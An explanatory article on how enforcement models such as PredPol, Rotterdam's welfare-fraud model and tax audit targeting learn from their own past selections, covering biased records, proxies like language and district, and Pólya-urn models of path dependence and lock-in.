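# Path dependence and feedback in learned enforcement systems

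## How enforcement decisions become training data

A learned enforcement system is a model, trained on data, that helps an authority or online platform decide whom, where or what to check, stop, audit or sanction. Police forces use such models to choose streets to patrol, tax offices to choose returns to audit, benefit agencies to choose claimants to investigate, and platforms to choose posts to review. Much of the training data comes from the same organisation's earlier checks. When a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from, they create a feedback loop. This loop can lead to path dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on early events or starting records as well as on how people behave now.

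Even before machine learning, a food inspector who kept going back to a restaurant that had failed the year before would build up a thick file on it and learn nothing about the one next door. A model used to choose inspection sites can create the same imbalance across a whole city at once.

In policing the best-known example is PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police and other American forces used to pick patrol areas. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe it, PredPol treats crime rather like earthquakes: each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its area for a while, as a tremor raises the odds of aftershocks. For area r at time t the predicted rate is

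λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times tᵢ, θ sets how strongly one incident breeds others, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The only data in the formula are the times and places of recorded incidents. Each day officers go to the areas with the highest predicted rates, and whatever they find there enters the next calculation. So PredPol predicts where somebody will record an incident, which may or may not be where crime happens. Vendors mostly keep their models private, though, and Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, caution that it is unclear whether any deployed policing model trains on arrests.

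French tax audits are a larger case. Leduc's report to the National Assembly, *L'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal* (2024), gives the share of business audits targeted using AI and data mining as 6 per cent in 2017 and nearly 56 per cent in 2023. Introducing the *Bilan du contrôle fiscal 2025* (2026) of the DGFiP, the French tax administration, the responsible minister put the 2025 share at over 57 per cent for businesses and over 63 per cent for individuals. These percentages overstate the role of learned models. Leduc points out that her series leaves out the national directorates, and "AI" here includes rules that tax specialists write by hand and searches for unusual returns, as well as models that learn from the results of past audits. Those models worried Leduc because they use past audits to target future ones, and she wanted the DGFiP to demonstrate periodically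 that its tools were free of bias.

Platforms constantly turn enforcement decisions into training data. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts for human review by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break the rules. Each time a reviewer makes a decision, Meta (2024) writes, "we use that information to train our technology". *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) describes a phased move to AI-first enforcement. Meta tests each new system by comparing its decisions to those of the company's most experienced reviewers, so human judgement is used in both training and testing.

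### One turn of the cycle

Most models that learn from past checks use supervised learning. Developers collect old cases, each with features (the facts available beforehand) and a label (the answer), and the training procedure adjusts the model until its output for each case is close to the label. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the US Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, uses commuting as an example. An algorithm trained on many journeys, with the weather and time of day as features and the duration as the label, can predict how long tomorrow's journey will take. In enforcement, the label is the finding from a check, such as fraud or no fraud, so only cases that somebody checked have labels.

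The Dutch city of Rotterdam provides a documented case of past investigations being used to choose new ones. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to flag possible welfare fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained enough of the system to analyze it in detail. The model was trained on records of past investigations, 12,707 of them according to a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Each person in the records was labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deceit. The model used 500 decision trees fitted to 315 variables, including age, gender, district, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by the model's score, which ranged from 0 to 1, and investigated the top 1,000 on average. Some of those people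 only had to show bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

Rotterdam then recorded the findings, pooled them with results from a random sample and from themed investigations (of all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, for instance), and retrained the model on new data every year.

Lighthouse Reports found that the training data differed greatly from the population of recipients. Around half the people in the data had the fraud label, whereas only about 21 per cent of recipients whom the city had investigated at random had broken a rule. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of recipients but 0.4 per cent of the training data. The data included 52 of them, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age influenced the score more than any other variable, and being young raised it, so the model gave its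 highest scores where the city had hardly any evidence. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this distortion came from the model's own selections and how much came from tips and themed investigations, because the city did not disclose which cases had come by which route.

A tax office can avoid the feedback loop by not using its ordinary audits as training data. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores individual returns with a formula based on research audits, which it designs to represent taxpayers in general. Its newer models flag unusual patterns in current returns and do not rely on past audit results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration considered this a missed opportunity and recommended using audit results to refine the models. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. The advice is sensible because audit results could reveal that a model keeps flagging harmless deductions,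 but following it would also let the agency's earlier choices of whom to audit influence the data.

### What the records leave out

Enforcers would like to know the true offence rate, which includes violations that nobody records. They rarely do, because measuring it requires random checks, which use scarce staff time on people who have mostly done nothing wrong.

The Cour des comptes (2025) notes in *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* that the French tax administration has long audited only taxpayers it has some reason to pick, so those it audits are not a representative sample of taxpayers. In 2022 it audited 539 firms at random. These audits led to corrections in 23.7 per cent of cases, against 33.6 per cent for targeted audits. The average yield differed far more, at €17,592 per random audit and €131,700 per targeted one, and the administration has not repeated the experiment because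 the yield was low. However, 63.8 per cent of the countries the OECD surveyed carry out random tax audits.

Extrapolating from targeted checks can produce badly wrong estimates. The French statistics institute put the country's shortfall in value-added tax at €20–25 billion, while the tax administration put it at €6–10 billion. According to the Cour des comptes, the estimates differ because the institute used only on-site audits, the most heavily targeted kind, while the administration also included desk audits, which are much more numerous and usually find less.

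Even a random audit finds only what the auditor is able to detect, and for most crimes the police have no equivalent of a random audit. Chouldechova and Roth point out that the data behind models that predict reoffending record who is arrested, not who commits crimes. Researchers who want to compare actual crimes with recorded ones generally have to simulate them. The policing simulation in *FairSense* (2025), for example, starts with a synthetic list of every crime that will take place, then randomly determines which ones the police discover, with a higher chance of discovery near the predicted hotspots.

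Incidents enter the records by two main routes. A discovered incident is a violation that is on file because the enforcer was there to look: a patrol sees a drug sale, an auditor opens the books. A reported incident is on file because a victim or bystander came forward. Ensign and colleagues write the flow of data from an area A as

w_d · d_A + w_r · r_A

where d_A is the rate at which visiting officers discover incidents, r_A is the rate at which residents report them, and the weights w_d and w_r add up to one. Only the discovered part depends on where the model sent the patrols. The reported part keeps arriving from streets that no patrol visits, which makes it valuable, although it carries distortions of its own, since people differ in what they report and about whom.

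The share of cases that come from reports varies with the offence and with policy. Burglary victims usually call the police, but drug buyers don't report their own purchases. Rotterdam received anonymous tips. Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta moved away from this partly because many of the resulting decisions were of little use for training. Meta's new system for ranking posts produces more useful training data, but it also gives the company's own technology more influence over which cases that data comes from.

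### Three meanings of bias

People who call an enforcement system biased may mean that its records measure offending inaccurately, that one group carries more of the burden than another, or that someone has broken discrimination law. Each can happen without the others. Suppose a town has two districts, Eastside and Westside, with 1,000 benefit claimants in each.

Suppose the town checks 200 claimants at random in each district, finds 20 breaches in each and treats everyone alike, but a software fault records every Westside breach twice. The data then wrongly show that Westside's breach rate is twice Eastside's, even though nobody has discriminated and no Westside claimant has yet faced an extra check.

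Suppose instead that there is no fault and the districts really differ, with 10 per cent of claimants in Eastside and 20 per cent in Westside breaking the rules. The town knows this and checks 100 people chosen at random in Eastside and 200 in Westside. An honest claimant now has a 10 per cent chance of being checked in Eastside and a 20 per cent chance in Westside. This burden is unequal, but the record is accurate. The policy is probably also lawful, provided the districts are not a proxy for ethnicity or another protected trait.

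Suppose offence rates, records and the number of checks are equal everywhere. On Monday, a clerk with one check left to assign has two files that are identical except for gender, and picks the woman because she is a woman. On Tuesday, the same clerk faces the same choice and picks the man because he is a man. The totals balance, but both choices would very likely be unlawful under a statute like the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, which forbids direct and indirect discrimination by gender, among other grounds.

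Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model for screening benefit applications, which the city shelved in November 2023 after a pilot. Its first version flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. Among applicants who needed no investigation, it flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch, an unequal burden. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake (40 per cent against 33). These figures cannot show whether the records mismeasured either group, because they assume the label "investigation worthy" is correct, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. On the separate legal question, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the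 basis of origin.

American tax audits are closer to a case of unequal burden alone. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. Yet the IRS's research audits, which avoid the selection problem by sampling at random, show that the likelihood of understating tax rises with income. US discrimination law does not generally treat low income itself as a protected ground.

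### Reproducing, preserving and amplifying a bias

Chouldechova and Roth warn that standard methods, given biased data, "may reproduce, reinforce, and potentially exacerbate existing biases". Reproducing, reinforcing and exacerbating bias are different processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Two hypothetical districts have the same true offence rate, but past policing has left 60 incidents on file for one and 40 for the other. The force has 100 patrols per round, and in either district ten patrols discover one incident on average.

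If biased records show 60 incidents in one district and 40 in another, a model trained on them once can reproduce the bias by recommending 60 patrols for the first district and 40 for the second. This requires no feedback loop. A loop begins when the patrols' findings are added to the records. If the 60 patrols find six incidents and the 40 find four, the totals become 66 and 44, and the first district still has 60 per cent. In this case the loop preserves the bias, and the new data appear to confirm the original records.

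Suppose instead that the force sends all 100 patrols to whichever district ranks higher. They find ten incidents there, the totals become 70 and 40, and that district's share rises to 64 per cent. After another round it is 67 per cent, and it keeps climbing. This amplification results from changing only the rule that turns scores into patrols; the opening records and the residents' behaviour are the same as before.

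Reinforcement learning also closes the feedback loop, but it needs no labels. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A patrol scheduler might send a car to the station square, receive a reward of 2 because the officers made two arrests, and become more likely to send a car there again. It never receives the right answer, and it gets no information about the streets where it sent no car. A label describes a case, such as whether a tax return understated the tax due, and is true or false whoever checks it, whereas a reward scores an action according to what the designers decided to count. A badly chosen reward therefore gives the whole system the wrong goal, even if every arrest in the file is correct, while a wrong label misdescribes one case.

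## How past enforcement puts bias into the records

One wrong label among thousands does a model little harm, but errors that lean the same way do far more, because a training procedure can't distinguish them from a real pattern. Such errors enter enforcement records at several points. Officers look harder in some places than in others. Victims in some districts rarely call the police. Whoever takes a complaint decides whether to record it and how to classify it, and some officers file false reports.

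When a crime is missing from police records, it is often impossible to tell afterwards whether nobody reported it or the police didn't record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. The records therefore contain too few crimes for both the white working-class residents and the racially mixed communities, but for different reasons. The study treats reporting and recording as a single step because local police forces almost never release the information needed to separate them.

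### Where officers look: drug crime in Oakland

Drug offences enter police records mostly because an officer went looking for them. Lum and Isaac (2016) chose to study them in *To predict and serve?* partly for this reason, and partly because a national health survey covers illegal drug use, which provided a count of offenders that didn't come from the police. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California (a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city) to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

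Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, and higher mainly where more people lived, but the police's drug arrests for 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents were largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside the clusters.

Some of that gap may have innocent causes. The survey estimates put drug users where they live, whereas the police record a drug crime where they find it. Lum and Isaac address this objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the non-profit behind the study. They argue that most drug use takes place indoors, at home or at parties and clubs, and that about 65 per cent of the incidents in their data involved possession rather than dealing. They also explain that "arrests" was a simplification that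 includes drug incidents in which no one was arrested. Street dealing could well account for part of the difference between the two maps, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 200.

Lum and Isaac then ran two simulations. In the first, they applied PredPol's published algorithm to the Oakland drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square. It mostly flagged the squares that the police had already over-recorded. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people who were neither Black nor white at 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have been targeted at disproportionately high rates. Estimated drug use was about the same in every racial group, though slightly highest among white residents, at just over 15 per cent, according to the American Mathematical Society's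 account of the study. The algorithm's recommendations did not affect the records it received on later days, so this run shows a model reproducing a bias without a feedback loop.

The second simulation adds a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac reasoned that officers under pressure to be productive might find more crime the longer they stay in a place. They therefore raised the number of observed crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the higher figure into the next day's forecast. They tracked the ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted squares to the rate elsewhere. With the extra 20 per cent, this ratio rose further and further above the baseline run, as the algorithm placed more and more of the city's predicted drug crime in the squares it was already targeting.

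The comparison with drug use assumes that people answer health surveys fairly honestly, that national patterns of drug use hold in Oakland, and that drug crime happens roughly where users live. Lum and Isaac point out that the feedback result does not depend on these assumptions. It does depend on patrols finding extra crime and deterring little of it. The 20 per cent figure is a supposition, and it may be too high for other offences. A trial in Pittsburgh that targeted serious violent crime produced four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. The simulation also covers only one year, and the multiple measures how sharply the forecast separates targeted squares from the rest, which could grow even if every patrol kept going to the same places.

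Oakland was not a PredPol customer, and in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing* the company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that PredPol does not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It works from reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. So the Oakland figures don't show what PredPol did in any city. Lum and Isaac answered that anyone who expects crime reports to solve the problem has to believe that those reports represent all crime equally well. PredPol's founders later found similar arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles whether software or human analysts chose the hot spots, according to The Markup (2021), though that could also mean that both were biased.

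### Who calls the police: Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that belief in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents twice a year whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, and has published the answers by district. Few cities have comparable data. In the first half of 2014, depending on the district, between 5 and 18 per cent of residents had been victims, and between 13 and 33 per cent of those victims had reported the crime.

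The researchers generated six years of artificial crime to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until only the reported share was left. They trained one PredPol-style model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares, about 6 per cent of the city, where it predicted the most crime. The simulation included no unfair treatment by officers, and patrols did not affect the data, so there was no feedback loop. The conditions even favoured the models, because the artificial crimes followed the kind of mathematical process they assume.

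The model given all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model given only reported crimes did not. Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, and the second model predicted only 20 per cent of its true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, it predicted 126 per cent of the true number. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simpler model, a moving average of past counts, made similar errors, which suggests that they come more from the data than from PredPol's formula.

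Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, gave most districts a more accurate number of hot spots. But the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because every square in a district was scaled up by the same factor, regardless of how much of its own crime had gone unreported. Fixing that would take a separate representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

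Under-reporting has the opposite effect to Oakland's drug arrests, because districts where people don't call the police lose patrols they need. These aren't always poor or minority districts. In American survey data that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 63 per cent of robberies but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. One study of assaults found the highest reporting rate, 44 per cent, where both victim and offender were Black, against 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. The same neighbourhood's records could easily overcount drug crimes and undercount sexual assaults.

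The crimes in the Bogotá study are artificial, so it shows that unequal reporting is enough to distort predictions, but not how large the distortion is in any real police force. Simulations that start from real police data have a different weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, assumes that the police database contains every crime that happened and that all neighbourhoods have the same reporting rate. The paper lists both assumptions as limitations, describing the first as untrue and the second as unrealistic. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose reporting profile differs from that of otherwise similar areas, but an unusual profile is only a reason to investigate, not an estimate of the missing crime.

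### What officers write down

The Oakland and Bogotá studies both assume that the recorded incidents actually happened. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines police departments where that is doubtful. It uses "dirty data" to mean records produced by flawed, racially biased or unlawful policing. An earlier version of the article lists manipulated data, falsified reports, planted evidence and unconstitutional searches among these practices.

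These practices damage records in different ways. Planted evidence adds an offence that never took place. Commanders who want to show falling crime keep real offences out. Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints, which makes an area look safer than it is. An unlawful search may produce a true record, which would remain even if false ones were removed. If officers illegally search a hundred young men on one side of town and find drugs on five, all five entries are correct, but the records don't show how many young men on the other side, whom nobody searched, were carrying drugs.

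Richardson and colleagues studied Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona in detail. More widely, at least 13 cities experimented with predictive policing after coming under federal investigation or a court-supervised settlement over such practices, according to Boing Boing's summary. Arrests clearly did go into a prediction system in Chicago, where police used location and arrest data to compile a "heat list" of about 400 people they expected to be involved in violent crime. One of them, Robert McDaniel, was 22 and had no violent record when a police commander came to his home in 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, in Richardson's study Chicago's predictive systems singled out essentially the same groups that the Justice Department had identified as targets of biased policing.

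Learning from biased records would produce that overlap, but so could real differences in violence between neighbourhoods. Nobody has traced a particular prediction back to a particular false report. In Maricopa County, the police of Mesa used PredPol and those of Glendale used another system, but Akpinar and colleagues think it is difficult to draw firm conclusions because so little is public about the data behind either. Schultz himself spoke of "a substantial risk" that such data could corrupt predictions. He and his co-authors also deliberately chose places with a known history of misconduct, so their cases can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

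### Benefit files

Police record little crime on streets they don't patrol, so a crime-count model like PredPol predicts little crime there. Benefit-fraud models usually learn only from people whom officials investigated, so in principle investigating one group more often need not make that group appear more prone to fraud. Bias depends more on how officials chose whom to investigate and how they turned the results into labels.

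Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) describes how the city built its welfare-fraud model. The city trained its first models on investigations from 2007 to 2015, covering about 33,000 people. Nearly all of these investigations began with a signal, such as a tip from a resident, which is why irregularities were much more common in the training data than in the city's random samples. Lighthouse Reports explains how this can create a false pattern. If tips uncover fraud more often than themed investigations do, and women mostly enter the data through tips while men enter through themed investigations, a model will link being a woman to fraud even if women and men break the rules equally often.

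Rotterdam's figures confirm that the method of selection made a big difference. The city ended a benefit or reclaimed money after 56 per cent of its investigations in one small group it had selected by "matching". The figure was 27 per cent among the 3,957 men living alone whom it investigated, hardly more than the 24 per cent among 771 people it had picked at random.

Past investigations had also altered the files. An early model learned that people who lived outside Rotterdam, in Breda or Suriname for example, were often receiving benefits irregularly. This was true but useless, since investigators had most likely entered those addresses after discovering them. The project team therefore reconstructed each file as it had stood before the investigation. For people who had been investigated several times, the team used the first investigation that had found an irregularity. This makes people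 who are checked more often more likely to be labelled "irregular", even if they behave no differently, a problem the report does not discuss. If every check has a one-in-five chance of finding something, a person checked once has a 20 per cent chance of getting the label, and a person checked four times has a 59 per cent chance.

In the model's first live test, in 2017, the city investigated 151 people drawn from the thousand highest scores and 101 drawn at random, without telling the investigators who was in which group. Investigations led to a stopped benefit or a repayment demand for 40 per cent of the high scorers and 31 per cent of the others, a gap that could be chance. The gap in stopped benefits alone, 22.5 per cent against 8.9, was too large to be chance, so the model did better than random selection at finding those cases. But the city had investigated everyone in the high-scoring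 group before the test, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. The project team cautions that such comparisons describe the group and don't explain the scores.

The city retrained the model every year, as the Dutch government's Algorithm Register also records in *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The training data came partly from cases that the model itself had selected, which makes this a documented feedback loop. The city has not released the fraud labels, so it is unknown whether the bias grew from year to year.

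The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is far better known, but there is less evidence about the training data. The tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back from some of them. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. From 2013, the authority's benefits branch, Toeslagen, used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks, though how much the model contributed to the scandal remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each application with examples of correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators and scored it from 0 to 1. Every month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications without being told what had raised the scores.

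Toeslagen called the model self-learning and told investigators that it improved as staff kept adding new examples. Toeslagen therefore certainly retrained the model, but these statements don't show where the examples came from. The model was learning from its own earlier selections if the examples came from manual checks it had triggered, but not if they came from random samples. There is no documentation of training before March 2016.

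### Why deleting nationality does not delete the bias

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The data protection authority ruled this discriminatory, but Toeslagen had already dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer added predictive value. The tax authority said this was because better public information and a better application form had reduced errors. Another possible explanation is that the other indicators already contained the same information, in which case removing this one would have changed hardly anyone's score. The model kept giving low-income applicants high risk scores until July 2020, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021), and income may well have partly taken the place of nationality in the scoring.

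A proxy is a feature that stands in for another. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code, which looks neutral but may correlate with nationality or ethnicity.

A model can reproduce much of the bias in past inspections without access to anyone's group if it has a proxy, such as district. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and 10 per cent of each break the rules. Inspectors have checked half of group A and a tenth of group B, so there are 50 breaches on file for A and 10 for B. A developer who wants to be fair deletes the group column but keeps the district. Four-fifths of A live in the north and four-fifths of B in the south, so the north has 42 recorded breaches per 1,000 residents (40 from A and 2 from B) and the south has 18. A model that counts recorded breaches will rank the north first. If inspectors now check everyone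 in the north and no one in the south, they check 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so the ratio of A's inspection rate to B's falls only from five to one to four to one.

Deleting the column for group membership doesn't remove the bias, because the bias is in the recorded breaches that the model learns to predict. The model will use whatever remaining features help to predict them. Deleting the district as well would help in this example, but real files have hundreds of features, and several that look harmless can together reveal group membership even if none does alone. If the agency erases group membership entirely, it also can't check whether its model treats the groups differently.

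Rotterdam's model did not use nationality as an input, but around 20 of its variables concerned language, which acted as a proxy. The Pulitzer Center recounts that the alderman Richard Moti told a Dutch broadcaster there was "no bias in both the input and output". Lighthouse Reports tested the model on two copies of the training data, changing only the language variables so that everyone had poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch. The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results.

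Some of the link between language and irregularity might be real. People who struggle with Dutch may misread the rules and make more honest mistakes, which Rotterdam's label included along with fraud. The city would then be using the model to send investigators to people who need a clearer letter.

Rotterdam eventually conceded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It tried to develop a better model but gave up because it could not rule out links to nationality or origin. According to the register entry that records this, the old model did not process age. However, age was the most important variable in the model the city gave Lighthouse Reports. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

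## Path dependence: equal offending, unequal records

In the earlier example, two districts had equal offending but records of 60 and 40 incidents. The 60:40 ratio persisted when patrols were divided in proportion to the records, and grew more lopsided when every patrol went to the district with more recorded incidents. That example assumed that patrols always find the average number of incidents. Real discoveries depend partly on luck, and early luck can have a lasting effect on the records. Economists developed much of the theory of such lasting effects in the 1980s, while trying to explain why one technology beats another.

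### Typewriters and the side of the road

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, which grew out of a Milwaukee inventor's attempts to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs soon avoided the jams altogether. But touch typing, which arrived later that decade, used the QWERTY layout. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had a reason to buy the one most typists knew. By the mid-1890s, the American industry had settled on QWERTY.

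Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, points out that critics have seriously contested the facts of the keyboard story and of David's other examples, such as the victory of VHS over Beta. But the concept doesn't depend on the keyboard story being true, and David wrote that one story couldn't establish how much of the world works this way. David (2007), in *Path dependence*, also distinguished path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient result, since a process can depend on its history and still produce an acceptable result.

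Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep left, the better it is to keep left. A dog running into the road at the wrong moment might determine which side everyone ends up using, and after that nobody gains by switching. This is lock-in, the extreme form of path dependence, in which a system can't leave its early choice on its own.

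Path dependence is also different from persistence. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, observes that history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run. If an inspector alternates between two restaurants, yesterday's visit completely determines today's, yet each restaurant gets half the visits in the long run, wherever the inspector began. Now suppose a police force has 60 incidents on file for district A and 40 for district B, and from now on chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. After 1,000 more discoveries, the totals will be around 560 and 540, and A's share will have dropped from 60 per cent to about 51. The old bias persists for a while, but A's share approaches 50 per cent as discoveries accumulate.

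### Patrols in proportion to past records

The result changes if the force chooses where to patrol from the file instead of by tossing a coin. Ensign and colleagues model this case with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory that David had also used for keyboards. The urn holds one red ball for every incident on file in district A and one black ball for every incident in B. Each day a single officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. With probability λ, the same in both districts, the officer discovers an incident and adds another ball of that colour.

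The example assumes that the officer has no prejudice, invents no crimes and discovers crime at its true rate wherever the day's patrol is. The only flaws are the starting records and the absence of new records from any district without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues aim for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so here each district should get half the patrols.

If A has a records and B has b, the officer goes to A with probability a/(a + b). The next discovery also falls in A with that probability, because λ is the same on both sides and cancels out. A higher offence rate fills the urn faster but has no effect on the proportions. The expected share of A after the next discovery is

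(a/(a + b)) · ((a + 1)/(a + b + 1)) + (b/(a + b)) · (a/(a + b + 1)) = a/(a + b)

which is exactly the share it had before. On average, then, nothing pulls the records towards the true answer of one half, and nothing pushes them further away from it.

Within a single run, each district's share of the records changes by smaller and smaller steps. When districts A and B have one record each, a discovery in A raises its share from 50 to 67 per cent. When A has 600 records and B has 400, another discovery in A raises its share by about 0.04 of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle in every run, and early discoveries have the most influence on where they settle.

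The possible resting places follow a known pattern. According to the theorem that Ensign and colleagues use, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

where a and b are now the starting counts. The true offence rate does not appear in it.

Suppose each district starts with one record. Page calculates the chance of three discoveries in A followed by one in the other district as 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 20. If the lone discovery comes first, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1 in 20. Four different orders produce this three-to-one split, so its total probability is 1 in 5. The same calculation gives 1 in 5 for each of the other four splits. Every split remains equally likely however many discoveries follow, so A could end up with any share of the patrols in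 the long run.

| Starting records, A and B | A's average long-run share | Range covering 95% of runs | Chance that B ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 50% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 29% to 71% | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% | 2% |

When each district starts with one record, half of all runs end with one district getting more than three-quarters of the patrols. When each starts with ten, about 37 per cent of runs still give one district over 60 per cent. A force in this position would have a lasting disparity even if its original records were unbiased, purely because of which discoveries happened to come early.

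If the file starts with 60 and 40 records, the long-run share stays near 60 per cent. A bigger archive makes this worse in one respect, because the share becomes more predictable without getting closer to one half. Starting with 600 and 400 records narrows the 95 per cent range to between 57 and 63 per cent.

Runaway amplification is something else, because there a small difference grows until it dominates the allocation. In the equal-rate urn, the expected share doesn't grow at all. It's easy to mistake one for the other by looking at raw totals. After 1,000 discoveries, a 60 to 40 start will typically have become something like 660 to 440, and the gap between the districts will have widened from 20 incidents to 220. An analyst who also had the patrol logs could see that a patrol finds just as much in B as in A. The urn contains only counts of incidents, so the model never uses that information.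 (Once the offence rates differ even slightly, the urn behaves quite differently, as the next section explains.)

Page objects to using this urn as the standard example of path dependence, because what happens next depends only on the totals of past discoveries, not their order. He reserves "path dependent" for processes in which order matters, and calls the urn "phat dependent", using an anagram of "path". The urn does qualify under David's definition, which requires only that remote events can influence the eventual outcome. Order does matter in a program like PredPol, which gives recent incidents more weight.

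In the urn, giving old records less weight makes an old bias worse instead of removing it. Ensign and colleagues tried a version in which each ball has a small chance of disappearing every round. They knew of no general formula for its long-run behaviour, but a simple argument gives the result when offence rates are equal. Deletion ignores colour, so A's expected share stays the same, but the urn stops growing and the changes in A's share stop shrinking. That share keeps wandering until one district loses its last record, and from then on no patrol goes there. Starting from 60 and 40, A has about a 60 per cent chance of being the district still patrolled. With thousands of live records, this could take far longer than any police force would keep the software, but with a few dozen it could happen while the software is still in use.

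### Always patrolling the district with the most records

The officer in the urn model chooses a district each day by a random draw, with probabilities proportional to the districts' records. Ensign and colleagues use the same kind of draw when they simulate PredPol, although police using the program go to the areas it ranks highest. With two districts and one patrol, that means going to the higher-ranked district every time.

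A start of 60 and 40 then becomes 1,060 and 40 after 1,000 discoveries, and A has 96 per cent of the records and all of the patrols. A start of 51 and 49 becomes 1,051 and 49. B's total would stay at its starting figure even if B had twice as much offending as A, because no patrols go there to discover it. To find out whether its feedback loop is dangerous, a department therefore has to examine how it uses the scores as well as how it collected the data.

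Arthur describes the same outcome for two competing technologies when all buyers have identical tastes. The first buyer picks whichever is slightly better. That purchase improves it further, so the next buyer picks it too, and the rival is "incapable of getting started".

Lock-in can also arrive after a period of real competition. In Arthur's main model, half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they turn up in random order. A buyer who prefers B gets a payoff of a + s·n_A from choosing A and b + s·n_B from choosing B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is the benefit each of them adds, and b is larger than a. This buyer will give up on B once

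n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

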